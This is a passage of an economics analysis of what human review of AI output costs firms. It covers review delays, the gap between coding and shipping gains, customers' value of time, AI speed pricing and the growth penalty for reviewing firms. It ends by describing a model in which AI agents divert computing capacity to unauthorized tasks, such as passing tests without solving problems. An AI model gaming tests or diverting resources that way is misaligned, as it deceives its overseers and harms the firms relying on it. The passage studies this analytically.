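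The evidence on delay is weaker than the evidence on output, because the delay figures the study emphasizes do not come from its difference-in-differences design. AI-labeled changes spent about 20% longer in review than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also waited about 15% longer for a first human review and drew about 9% more comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. They may simply have been more complex in ways the data did not capture.

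The delay measured at such a company depends on how the company has adapted. Measuring all accepted pull requests at the 2025 peak would have shown a longer delay than doing so in April 2026, after much of the work had bypassed careful human review. Neither result would match the delay at a firm that kept a person commenting on every change. An estimate should therefore take the delay, the fraction reviewed and the catch rate from the same period. Combining the short delay of 2026 with the thorough review of 2024 would make review look better than it was at any time.

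Adding AI reviewers doesn't necessarily relieve the human ones. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests, perhaps partly because developers with the most to review are also the most likely to try AI. In interviews, developers favored moving work earlier in the process, for instance by having authors check their changes before asking a colleague to review them.

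### Why faster coding produces less extra software

A speed gain at one step increases output only if the later steps can keep up. Suppose an insurer's AI system drafts 60 policies an hour and its only underwriter reviews five. Doubling the drafting speed would not increase the number of policies issued. Dropping review would, but only until the insurer reached the next limit, such as the number of people who want a policy.

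In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how such gains shrink in software development. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were privately using AI too.

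Developers made about 40% more commits, or saved sets of changes, with AI tools that complete lines of code. Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180%. But the number of releases, the packaged versions users can install, rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the previous stage with new effort, such as human review. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one can replace the other. At zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra code without extra effort adds nothing. If the work arriving at a stage grows by a factor A and the effort there stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of:

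[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

θ is the percentage increase in the stage's output when 1% more work arrives. An elasticity of substitution of 0.25 fits the researchers' results, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ were 0.5, a 2.8-fold increase in arriving work would raise the stage's output by 24%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. The model treats later human effort as fixed, although developers who write code faster can spend more time on the remaining steps.

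The elasticity doesn't reveal how much of the gap is due to review, because the model's human effort also includes coordination and design decisions. The figures for each stage give some indication:

| Stage | Output with all three kinds of AI tool, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
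| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks by a factor of about seven between lines of code and pull requests, before colleagues normally have anything to review, and by a factor of about two between pull requests and releases. Formal review could directly account for none, some or all of the second drop, since testing and deciding what to ship also happen between a pull request and a release. Developers' own checks of AI-written code may explain part of the first drop, but the figures don't separate those checks from other work.

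At the company He and colleagues studied, review stopped few of the extra changes. Between early 2025 and April 2026, submitted pull requests per engineer grew 2.42 times, and accepted ones grew 2.31 times. But the company had loosened its review, so the figures don't show how many changes a strict review would have let through.

Releases are also an imperfect measure of output. A team that ships a new version every Friday makes the same number of releases no matter how many improvements each one contains. The 30% figure could therefore understate the gain in useful software.

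Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces they studied, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been worse, or customers may need more time to find them. So a firm that dropped review and released more software would not necessarily gain customers.

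### Idle agents and the clock

Firms that use AI agents can easily measure how long the agents wait for people, but this wait can be much longer than the delay that review causes. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the AI company's own workforce. By August 2026, agents worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour that employees worked, and the researchers concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for agents' output.

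Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for human input. If so, the sessions lasted five times as long as the agents' working time. This does not mean that review made Anthropic's products take five times as long to finish.

Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that measuring agents' idle time by the clock counts a person who goes home for the night as a bottleneck. Suppose an agent works for two hours during the day and waits one hour for replies, then asks a question at 17:00 that its user answers at 9:00 the next morning. The agent was idle for 17 of 19 hours (89%) by the clock, but for one of three hours (33%) if only office hours are counted.

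An overnight wait for approval counts as delay only if the work would otherwise have moved forward during the night. It counts if a rival's agents would have continued without approval and delivered the product the next morning, but not if the finished work would have sat untouched until a colleague arrived at 9:00. An analyst who excludes every night is therefore making as large an assumption as one who includes them all.

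An agent waiting for input may also have finished its task and be waiting for its user to think of another, rather than for a review. This idle time doesn't delay any customer's work.

People can also run several agents at once. Five agents that each work 20% of the time do as much work as one agent that never stops, and their user may be busy all day. Unlike an idle employee, an idle agent costs the firm very little. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

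Agents can spend most of their time waiting even without human review. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed agents that built 11 features of a phone app overnight. Another agent approved their plans, and two AI systems reviewed their code. The model was active for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. The rest went to activities such as running tests, building the app and waiting for messages. After some process changes, the next run produced twice as many features. This was one developer's project, and the agent that sorted the log estimated its own error at about 10%. But it shows that an analyst can't attribute all of an agent's inactive time to human review.

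If people at Anthropic read everything its agents write, the delay would be far longer than the measured waiting time. Hochstein cites the study's estimate that, in engineering and research, reading a week's output from one employee's agents would take 424 hours. An engineer would need more than ten full-time colleagues just to read it all.

A firm can avoid most of these problems by measuring when customers receive the product. The insurer could let a small random sample of low-risk policies skip review and compare their delivery times with those of similar reviewed policies. If the unreviewed policies reached customers 20 hours sooner on average, d would be 20 hours for that kind of policy, however long the files or agents had waited inside the company. The sample should stay small because each file that skips review also shortens the queue for the others.

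## How strongly customers respond to delay

The insurer loses customers over a day's delay only if some of them would rather buy elsewhere, or not buy at all, than wait. The earlier example assumed that customers would accept a day's wait for $3 off a $600 policy. A figure like this is hard to observe because few firms sell the same product with different waiting times. Researchers usually have to infer it from choices between products that differ in other ways too.

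### How a choice model gives the value of time

A choice model gives each offer a score, called its utility, which is higher the more attractive the offer is:

utility = quality − γ × price − α × wait

Here γ is the utility a customer loses for each extra dollar, and α is the utility lost for each extra day of waiting. The value of time is the ratio of the two:

v = α ÷ γ

If γ is 0.00833 and α is 0.025, v is $3 a day, the value that gave the insurer a 2.5% loss of sales in the earlier example.

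In the most common version, the logit model, customers also have random tastes that the researcher can't see. An offer's market share is then:

share = e^utility ÷ sum of e^utility over all options, including buying nothing

The price elasticity in this model, without its minus sign, is γ × price × (1 − share). Putting that into the sales formula cancels out the price:

percentage of sales lost ≈ α × d × (1 − share)

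For an insurer with a very small market share and a delay d of one day, this again gives 2.5%. A firm that has measured how its sales respond to delay can use the formula without knowing the value of time, v. It needs v only if it has to use evidence from elsewhere or wants to know what discount would make up for the wait.

To estimate α and γ separately, researchers need offers whose prices and waits don't always move together. If every slow insurer were also cheap, nobody could tell whether customers chose it for the low price or because they didn't mind the wait.

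### A second in the drive-through

*How Much Is a Reduction of Your Customers' Wait Worth?* (Allon, Federgruen and Pierson, 2011) applies a choice model to fast-food drive-throughs in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Pierson's dissertation, *Price Competition and the Impact of Service Attributes* (2012), describes the data and method in detail.

The researchers phoned the 388 drive-through outlets of six hamburger chains to ask the price of a standard meal, which averaged about $5 at McDonald's. They bought waiting times from a trade magazine's 2005 survey, in which national averages ranged from 173 seconds at Wendy's to 269 at White Castle. To calculate how far potential customers were from each outlet, they used government data on where people lived and worked.

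They had no sales figures, because the chains treat these as strategic secrets. Instead, they worked backward from prices, on the assumption that each outlet charges its most profitable price:

1. Guess the coefficients of the choice model, and calculate how many meals each outlet would sell and how many customers it would lose by charging more.
2. Find the unit cost at which the outlet's actual price would be its most profitable one.
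3. Compare this cost with the average for the outlet's chain.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the cost differences within each chain are as unrelated as possible to local conditions, such as the distance to the nearest other outlet.

The last step works because a nearby competitor should affect what an outlet can charge, but not what its burgers cost to make. The method lets researchers study an industry whose companies won't share their sales data. But the estimates would be wrong if owners copied their neighbors' prices. The sales figures in the results are also the model's predictions, not observed sales.

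In the preferred version, α was 0.0237 per second and γ was 0.492 per dollar. Avoiding a second of waiting was therefore worth 4.8 cents to a customer, or about $173 an hour, almost ten times the average wage of $18. Other versions of the model gave between 4.0 and 5.4 cents. Customers minded a second in line more than three times as much as a second of driving to the outlet. Leaving waiting out of the model overstated customers' sensitivity to price by about 10%, and the same omission could affect price elasticities estimated in other industries.

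Pierson then tested an industry maxim that serving customers seven seconds faster raises sales by 1%, interpreting the 1% as one percentage point of market share. The table shows what the model predicts if only one chain becomes seven seconds faster and all outlets then adjust their prices.

| Chain that becomes faster | Initial market share | Gain in market share | Gain in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
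| McDonald's | 59.5% | 3.0 points | 12% |
| Burger King | 24.1% | 2.4 points | 13% |
| Wendy's | 14.2% | 1.6 points | 13% |
| White Castle | 2.0% | 0.3 points | 14% |
| Dairy Queen | 0.2% | 0.03 points | 14% |
| Steak 'n Shake | 0.1% | 0.02 points | 14% |

The average gain is 1.2 points, so the maxim holds on average but for almost no individual chain. (A few figures in the dissertation's text are slightly different, such as 15% more sales for McDonald's.) If all six chains became seven seconds faster, each would sell about 11% more, and their market shares would barely change.

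Only 7% of the extra customers at a faster McDonald's would come from the other five chains. The rest would otherwise have eaten at home or somewhere else. The logit model nearly guarantees this result. It assumes that a faster chain attracts customers from each alternative roughly in proportion to that alternative's share, and 86% of potential customers initially chose none of the six chains. The study is therefore weak evidence on how many customers a slow firm loses to its direct rivals.

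The size of the effect is also doubtful. The maxim refers to sales, and if it means a 1% rise, the model's prediction is more than ten times too high. With the same price sensitivity, a 1% gain would imply that customers value their time at only about $10 an hour. The model also predicts implausible growth. According to its coefficients, McDonald's should have roughly tripled its sales in the county by cutting its average wait from 224 to 158 seconds between 2005 and 2008.

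One likely cause is that the data contain only six different waiting times, one for each chain. If people preferred Wendy's for its food, that preference could be mistaken for an effect of its speed. The researchers adjusted for each chain's number of outlets or its advertising, but they could not have estimated the effect of waiting if they had adjusted for every difference between chains. The estimates were also unstable. In most versions, three of the 20 runs produced estimates implying that customers liked to wait, and the researchers left these out of the average.

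### A day in the mail

Studies of online delivery use real sales figures and examine delays of days, which are closer to the delays that review causes. *Sooner or Later?* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment at Collage.com, a retailer of customized photo products. The retailer changed the delivery dates it promised on its website but shipped orders as fast as before. Across 212,340 transactions in 7,090 cities, promising delivery one day sooner raised sales by 0.73%.

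The American Marketing Association's *Is Faster Delivery Worth It for Your Firm's Bottom Line?* describes a study of what happened when delivery became faster rather than slower. A US fashion retailer had shipped all its online orders from the eastern United States until it opened a second distribution center in the west. Online sales to western customers rose by 3.8%, and their purchases in the retailer's stores rose by 1.8%. The retailer had not announced the change, so customers had to notice it for themselves, and the effect grew over time. The online gain was about 1.45% per business day saved.

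These effects are tiny compared with the drive-through estimate, in which one extra second reduces an outlet's sales by about 2%. If Collage.com's customers had a price elasticity of −2 and spent $50 per order, they would pay about 18 cents to avoid a day's wait. By the drive-through estimate, customers would pay that much to avoid a wait of less than four seconds. Possible flaws in the drive-through study may explain part of this gap, but people waiting for a parcel can also get on with their lives, while those in a drive-through can do little else.

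Customers waiting for an insurance policy are more like the second group. The insurer's assumed loss of 2.5% per day is roughly two to three times the effect in the delivery studies. That figure could still be right for insurance, but an insurer shouldn't use it without its own evidence.

### Fast loans and abandoned calls

Lending resembles insurance more than parcel delivery does, because a person or a computer has to approve each application. Moneywise, citing the Federal Reserve, reports that online mortgages take 20% less time to process than traditional ones. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that online lenders charged an interest premium of 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points, and that the borrowers who paid it were those most likely to value convenience. On a $300,000 loan, the premium is about $450 in the first year. If a traditional mortgage took 50 days and an online one took 40,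 borrowers would pay about $45 that year for each day saved.

But these borrowers also avoided paperwork and bank visits, so the premium doesn't show how much they paid for speed alone. It also isn't an upper limit on what speed is worth, since some might have paid more. Borrowers who stayed with a traditional lender either valued the speed and convenience together at less than the premium or never compared the two options.

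Call centers can measure impatience more directly, by recording how long callers wait before they hang up. But a caller who hangs up isn't necessarily a lost customer. If 10% of callers hang up and 70% of those call again later, only 3% don't call back, and some of these may have solved their problem another way. According to Pierson, nearly all planning models for call centers assume that the number of calls doesn't depend on the wait. A manager can use such models to decide how many people to hire for a given number of calls, but not to estimate how many customers switch to a rival because of slow service.

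### What AI developers charge for speed

AI developers sell the same product at several speeds, so their price lists show a market price for waiting. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens (pieces of words) at standard speed. Fast mode costs twice as much. Customers who let a request run in the background pay 30% less than the standard price if OpenAI may take up to two hours, and 40% less if it may take up to eight. Batch processing, which should finish within 24 hours according to OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ*, costs half the standard price.

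Anthropic's *Pricing* also lists fast mode, which generates output up to 2.5 times as fast, at twice the standard price, and batches at half price. In the summer of 2026, Google charged 1.8 times the standard price for priority service on its Gemini models and half price for batches.

Suppose a job costs $1 and takes ten minutes at standard speed, and that fast mode is 2.5 times as fast. At OpenAI's current prices, the customer's choices are:

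| Service | Price | Finished within | Extra charge per hour saved, compared with the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode | $2.00 | 4 minutes | $10.00 |
| Standard | $1.00 | 10 minutes | 16 cents |
| Two-hour window | $0.70 | 2 hours | 1.7 cents |
| Eight-hour window | $0.60 | 8 hours | 0.6 cents |
| Batch | $0.50 | 24 hours | – |

Customers pay far less to save an hour when the wait is already long. Most of the discount for waiting a day comes from the first two hours, so spreading it evenly over the day would badly underestimate the cost of a short delay. These waiting times are deadlines, and a customer whose job finishes early gives up less time for the discount.

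These prices also set limits on what individual customers think speed is worth. Customers who know about the two-hour window but pay the standard price must value the faster service at more than 30 cents per job. A firm that sold them the same output after a two-hour review would have to cut its price by more than 30% to keep them. Customers who already send their work in batches would hardly notice the review. The price lists don't show how many customers are in each group, and some customers pay the standard price for other reasons, such as to avoid rewriting their software.

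The prices also don't measure how impatient the average customer is, because they depend on the developer's costs and competition too. When Anthropic launched fast mode, Willison (2026) noted in *Claude* that it cost six times the normal price for a model 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic now charges twice the normal price for a similar gain in speed on its newer models, but customers probably didn't become that much more patient within ten months. OpenAI will raise the price of its even faster "ultrafast" service from three times the standard price to six times on March 1, 2027, and customers won't become twice as impatient that day.

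The slower services are also less reliable. OpenAI cancels whatever part of a batch is unfinished at the deadline. With flex processing, a half-price service that the company is phasing out, requests can fail for lack of capacity, according to OpenAI's *Flex processing*. Part of each discount therefore compensates customers for unreliability.

### Why estimates don't transfer freely

The value of time depends heavily on what the customer would otherwise be doing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that Anthropic intended fast mode for work such as live debugging and recommended standard speed for long unattended runs. In the example above, fast mode saves six minutes for $1. Those minutes are worth $6 if a programmer who earns $60 an hour would otherwise sit idle, but nothing if the job runs overnight.

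Insurance customers also differ in urgency. Suppose 5% of the insurer's customers need cover today because they are about to collect a car, and the rest can wait a week. Any delay past this evening could lose the insurer the whole 5%, but a second day would lose it almost nobody else. If a study measured a 5% loss from a one-day delay, applying that rate to each day of a four-day delay would wrongly predict a 20% loss. The insurer could avoid most of the real loss by reviewing urgent files first, which would take no extra labor.

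The same problem makes it risky to extrapolate between delays of seconds and delays of days. At the drive-through estimate of $173 an hour, a one-day delay would be valued at about $4,160, seven times the price of the policy.

Averages can also hide unreliable service. One insurer might deliver every policy after one day, while another delivers 90% immediately and the rest after ten days. The average delay is one day for both, but a customer who needs cover by Friday will prefer the first. Customers seem to value consistency, since OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises both higher speed and steadier speed at busy times. The drive-through study used only average waits, and Pierson suggests that later studies also include the standard deviation or the slowest tenth of waits.

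Unreliable review can lose an insurer even more customers if the insurer promises the longest time it might take. In 2020, Amazon told many shoppers that their orders would take a month, and some turned to faster sellers such as Walmart. In Emory Business' *Optimizing the delivery speed promise can boost sales* (2020), Ruomeng Cui, a researcher on the Collage.com experiment, says Amazon might have been able to deliver sooner. If review takes one day for most policies and five for a few, an insurer that promises every policy "within five days" may lose as many customers as if every review took five days.

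Customers who don't know about a delay can't respond to it when they buy. If the insurer's website gives no delivery time, the insurer won't lose first sales because of review delays, though it may lose renewals. The fashion retailer's customers noticed faster delivery because they ordered repeatedly, but people who buy insurance once a year will take longer to notice. The insurer also can't safely promise a policy sooner than review allows. In the Collage.com experiment, overly optimistic delivery promises raised sales but also led to more returns and fewer repeat customers.

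Sometimes a slow product loses sales because fewer people see it. INFORMS's *Fast Delivery at Wayfair* (2023) explains that products with fast shipping appear higher in the furniture site's search results. A seller there could lose sales through delay even if its customers didn't mind waiting. The same could happen to an insurer on a comparison website that ranked offers by speed.

Surveys tend to be the least useful evidence, because people can say they would pay without having to do so. In PYMNTS's *Why Time, Not Money, Now Defines Lender Value*, 73% of borrowers said they would pay for an instant loan payout. That doesn't show how much they would pay, or whether they would choose a slower lender once they saw the fee. An insurer could get better evidence by offering a same-day policy for an extra $3 and counting how many customers buy it.

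### Choosing a borrowed estimate

The best evidence would come from an experiment in which the insurer quoted randomly chosen visitors a delivery date one day later and kept to that date. But if 10% of visitors normally buy a policy, a 2.5% loss of sales would reduce that only to 9.75%, and detecting the difference reliably would take about 230,000 visitors in each group. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies a month has 10,000 visitors a month, so the experiment would take almost four years. If a five-day delay had five times the effect, testing it would take less than two months, but the insurer would have to assume that each day matters equally to estimate the effect of one day.

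Most firms will therefore have to take an estimate from existing studies. It is reasonable to use only studies in which the delay is about as long as the firm's, customers are equally free to do other things while they wait, and they learn of the delay at the same stage of the purchase. Among these, studies that varied the delay and counted sales deserve more weight than estimates based on prices, and surveys deserve the least.

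If the study reports the percentage of sales lost per day of delay, the firm should use that instead of a dollar value of time. Converting a dollar value into lost sales requires the price elasticity, which is another uncertain number. The firm can set the range using the lowest and highest estimates from the studies that fit. If those estimates come from another industry, it should halve the lowest and double the highest. The factor of two is a judgment, but customers' sensitivity easily varies that much. Even within Dutch health insurance, estimates of the price elasticity after the reform ranged from −0.9 to −2.2.

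For the insurer's one-day delay, this rule excludes the drive-through study, because the waits are too short and customers can't do much else in line, and the mortgage premium, because it reflects more than speed. The two delivery studies fit best if the insurer's website states a delivery date, although the fashion retailer's customers learned of the change only through experience. The studies give 0.73% and 1.45% of sales per day of delay, which the rule widens to a range of about 0.4% to 2.9%. For a $600 policy and an elasticity of −5, that puts the value of time between about 40 cents and $3.50 a day. If the website states no date, the lower end for first-time buyers should be zero.

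## From lost sales to growth, exit and market share

The insurer in the opening example loses 7.5% of its sales when it adds half of the $12 to its price and customers face a day's delay. That figure assumes nothing else changes. Over the following years, customers, rivals and the insurer all adjust, and the insurer could shrink slightly or go out of business.

### What happens after the first loss

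Customers take time to leave, because switching insurers means an evening of filling in forms and many people consider it only when their policy comes up for renewal. Suppose 7.5% of the insurer's customers would leave because of review if they compared offers, but only 30% of customers compare offers in any year. The insurer then loses 2.3% of its customers in the first year and 7.3% within ten years. If it measured the loss after one year, it would miss more than two-thirds of the eventual loss.

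The sales formula holds rivals' prices fixed, which is reasonable if only the insurer adds a review gate, but not if its rivals drop theirs. Suppose the insurer and all its rivals review, and the insurer sells 1,000 policies a month at $600, with a unit cost of $492. Its rivals then drop review, which cuts their costs by 2.4%. If they set prices like the Belgian manufacturers in the earlier study, and the insurer is a small part of the market, their prices also fall by 2.4%. The insurer cuts its own price by about 1%, although its costs haven't changed. Its price still rises about 1.5% relative to theirs, so with an elasticity of −5 it loses about 7% of its sales. Its margin falls from $108 to $102 per policy, and from $108,000 to about $95,000 a month in total.

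Whether the insurer survives this depends on its fixed costs, such as offices and software. At $60,000 a month, it stays comfortably profitable. At $100,000, a monthly profit of $8,000 becomes a loss of about $5,000, and the insurer must eventually change something or close.

Rivals might keep their savings instead of cutting prices. Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues (2025), in *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe*, found that German manufacturers increasingly responded to productivity gains by raising their markups, the ratio of price to cost. If the insurer's rivals did this, the insurer would lose few customers at first, but its rivals would have more money for advertising or new products.

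The insurer can also redesign its review. In an earlier example, reviewing only the riskiest tenth of policies turned a net cost of $3.55 per policy into a net saving of about $4.60. A penalty calculated for the original review therefore overstates the loss of a firm that adapts well. But some firms will avoid the penalty by telling reviewers to approve everything quickly, which eliminates most of the review.

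### A lower share or a widening gap

The insurer might lose only the customers who mind the higher price or the wait, and then grow as fast as the market at a lower but stable market share. Alternatively, lower profit could leave it with less to invest every year, so that it keeps growing more slowly than its rival and the gap compounds. If the insurer's sales stay flat while its rival's grow by 2% a year, its sales fall by 18% relative to the rival's over ten years, because 1 ÷ 1.02¹⁰ is 0.82.

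| Years after the start | Shortfall if the insurer settles 7.5% lower | Shortfall if it grows two points a year more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 18% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 33% |

The two paths are almost the same for the first two or three years, so the insurer can't tell which one it is on from its early losses alone and has to look at what is causing them.

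The firm's loss of market share will probably level off if the cost gap stays the same, the rival's savings don't help it expand or improve its product, and some customers have a reason to stay, such as a broker they trust. The loss will compound if firms pay for growth out of profit and can't easily borrow, or if a larger rival can spread its fixed costs over more sales and cut its price again.

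The gap can also widen if AI makes everything except review cheaper. Suppose review adds $12 to a service whose other costs are $480 and fall by 10% a year. After ten years, the other costs are $167, and review adds 7.2% to them, up from 2.5%. With the same pass-through and elasticity, the sales penalty from labor cost would grow from 5% to about 14%. This is more likely to happen to a software company than to an insurer, whose main cost is claims.

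If two firms each start with half the market and one becomes 18% smaller relative to the other, its share falls from 50% to 45%, a loss of 5 percentage points rather than 18.

### How strictly markets select on cost

Costs differ widely among firms in the same industry, which shows that competition doesn't quickly eliminate every firm with above-average costs. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that within narrowly defined US industries, the factory at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much as the one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. If both paid the same for labor and materials, the less productive factory's unit cost was almost twice as high. In China and India, the average productivity ratio was over five to one.

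A 2.5% cost gap is small by comparison. If productivity in the average US industry follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 2.5% cost increase would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, or from the 10th to about the 8th.

The gap can still do harm, because Syverson also reports that more productive firms are more likely to survive, in nearly every country, period and industry studied. Most productivity disadvantages fade. Productivity has a year-to-year persistence of 0.6 to 0.8, so a factory that is 10% less productive than its industry's average this year will typically be 6% to 8% less productive next year, and 1% to 3% less after five years. But the extra cost of a review gate doesn't fade unless the firm changes its review. Many firms survive a few bad years, but that is only limited evidence that they could survive a permanent gap.

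High-cost firms may also survive because customers like what they sell. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Most studies measure productivity by revenue, which mixes efficiency with price. Efficient producers tend to charge less, so this measure understates their efficiency. Foster and colleagues found that earlier research had understated how much both efficiency and demand affect survival. Survival depends on profitability, and a firm can be profitable because its costs are low or because customers will pay more.

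The survival of other high-cost firms is therefore reassuring only if the insurer has a similar advantage with customers, such as a good reputation, a convenient location or a human check that they value.

### From a cost gap to a growth gap

In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2018), Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues measured how strongly a factory's growth depends on its productivity. They compared productivity with the later change in employment in about two million yearly observations of US factories from 1981 to 2010, counting a closure as a loss of all jobs. A factory one standard deviation above its industry's average was about 1.5 times as productive as the average. Among factories owned by young high-tech firms (those less than five years old), such a factory grew faster over the following year than one of average productivity, by 16 percentage points in the 1990s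 but only 9 in the 2000s.

These results imply a growth gap of roughly one percentage point a year for the insurer. A standard deviation in high-tech manufacturing is about 40 log points, and a small gap of 1% is about one log point. The insurer's 2.5% cost gap is therefore about a sixteenth of a standard deviation, which corresponds to a sixteenth of the 16-percentage-point growth gap.

| Type of factory | Growth lead of a highly productive factory, 1990s | Same, 2000s | Growth gap from a 2.5% cost gap, 1990s | Same, 2000s |
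|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young firm, high-tech | 16 points | 9 points | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |
| Mature firm, high-tech | 5 points | 3 points | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Young firm, other industries | 9 points | 6 points | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Mature firm, other industries | just over 5 points | just under 5 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

If these gaps lasted for ten years, the firm would end up 2% to 9.5% smaller with review than without it. A growth gap of two points a year would have required a cost gap of about 5% among young high-tech firms in the 1990s, and about 30% among mature ones in the 2000s.

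The conversion could overstate or understate the penalty. Hiring and firing cost money, so firms often don't react to small changes, and a 2.5% gap may have less than a sixteenth of the effect of a gap sixteen times as large. The more productive factories may also have had better managers or more popular products, in which case their growth wasn't entirely due to lower costs. But firms respond more strongly to differences they expect to last, as they might with a review gate's cost.

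The figures also fit the settling path better than the compounding one. In the models that Decker and colleagues use, a firm's hiring depends on its current size as well as its productivity. A firm whose costs rise shrinks to a size that fits its new costs, then stops shrinking. The growth gap in the table measures how fast the firm approaches that size, so extending the gap over decades would exaggerate the loss.

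US retail is an example of a much larger gap over a longer period. According to Decker and colleagues, single-shop firms' share of retail sales and employment fell from half to a third between 1977 and 2007, almost entirely because of national chains that were about 30 log points more productive. The single-shop firms halved in size relative to the rest of the sector, growing about 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly. If the effect were proportional to the gap, a 2.5% cost gap would have reduced their share from 50% to just under 49% over the same period. But chains also offered a wider choice of goods, so their lower costs may not explain all of their growth.

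### A weaker link since 2000

More recent research finds that the weakening continued and also occurred in Europe. Biondi and colleagues studied 19 European countries, mostly from the early 2000s to about 2020. The rate at which jobs moved between firms fell by 21% on average. The response of employment to productivity weakened in most countries, and in about half of them the decline was statistically significant, at 2% to 6% a year. A comparable estimate for US manufacturing from 2000 to 2013 is a decline of about 4% a year. At the response rates measured in the 2000s, a 2.5% cost gap implies a growth gap of 0.2 percentage points a year in the United States and between 0.03 and 0.4 percentage points in Europe.

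Investment in buildings and equipment also became much less responsive to firms' productivity after the financial crisis, and that responsiveness has only partly recovered. Broberg, Marcolin and Sartori (2026) report this in *Declining and diverging investment responsiveness to firm productivity*, using data on firms in 17 OECD countries from 2003 to 2022. The decline was smaller among the most productive firms. Investment also responds less to productivity in industries that rely more on outside finance, so a rival with lower costs may not attract the capital it would need to expand. Akerman and Wong (2026), in *Rising Misallocation and Declining Business Dynamism*, link a similar decline in Sweden to labor and capital being less concentrated where they would produce the most.

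Researchers disagree about the cause. Decker and colleagues infer that it has become harder or more expensive for American firms to change the size of their workforce. Biondi and colleagues find that such costs are an unlikely explanation in German manufacturing, where productive firms raised their markups and used less labor-intensive methods instead of hiring. What to expect from AI depends on which explanation applies.

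### Whether rivals with AI will expand faster

A company that uses AI agents to do its work can double its output by renting more computing power, perhaps within a day, while a factory has to hire and train people and buy machines. If productive firms grew slowly after 2000 because they had to hire, productive firms that use AI agents may take customers from high-cost rivals much faster than these studies suggest. If the earlier firms grew slowly because they preferred higher markups, AI won't necessarily change that.

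The insurer's 2.5% gap would cost it two percentage points of growth a year only if growth responded about ten times as strongly as it did in mature high-tech firms in the 2000s. That is only twice the response of young high-tech firms in the 1990s, so the lower estimates are not reliable for a manager in a new and fast-growing AI market.

Employment studies could also miss this kind of growth, because a company that expands with AI agents may add many customers but few jobs. There is little sign of such a shift in Europe so far. Biondi and colleagues found that the movement of sales between firms there had slowed about as much as the movement of jobs, though their data end before companies used AI agents widely.

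To expand, a rival insurer needs a license and enough capital to pay claims, as well as the ability to do the work. If only 30% of customers compare offers each year, it can't win the other 70% that year, however fast it can expand. A translation agency's customers, by contrast, can send their next document to someone else the same afternoon. The agency in the earlier example also had a cost gap of over 300%, far larger than ordinary differences between competitors.

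### Firms can survive while review disappears

Evidence on productivity suggests that firms with much higher costs than their competitors can stay in business for decades. The penalty for high costs has probably shrunk since 2000. The European carbon studies are consistent with this, since most found little or no damage to regulated firms. If so, a firm that keeps a review gate costing it 2% or 3% has years to make the review cheaper, persuade customers of its value, or lobby for a rule that binds its rivals too.

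However, Kulveit and colleagues' argument that competition gradually pushes people out of decisions doesn't require such firms to close. A firm can drop its review gate and keep the same name, staff and customers. Inefficient factories often stay that way because their managers don't know how to improve them or would need years to do it, but any manager can stop review by changing a setting. If review costs the insurer a tenth of its profit, its owners may demand that change long before the insurer is in danger.

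A small competitive penalty is most likely to make firms drop human review where margins are thin, customers switch easily and managers can see that a rival has dropped its review without trouble. Firms are less likely to drop it if their owners value review for its own sake or expect a serious error to cost more than they would save. None of the productivity studies measured how often firms give up a costly practice under competitive pressure. They support the prediction that a gap of a few percent rarely ruins a firm within ten years, but they don't show whether the firm will still be reviewing by then.

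### When every firm verifies more

If all firms check their AI systems more closely, wages and prices change across the economy, and the effect can differ from what any single firm would expect. Pinter (2026) models this in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In the model, identical firms hand their computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent uses some of it for work that earns the firm money and diverts the rest to an unauthorized task that raises a score the agent values, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. When agents divert more capacity in total, the economy is more likely to suffer a common loss, an event that destroys part of its output.

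An agent diverts capacity until the next unit would be worth as much in useful work as in the unauthorized task:

m × marginal profit from useful work = ψ ÷ (b₀ + b)

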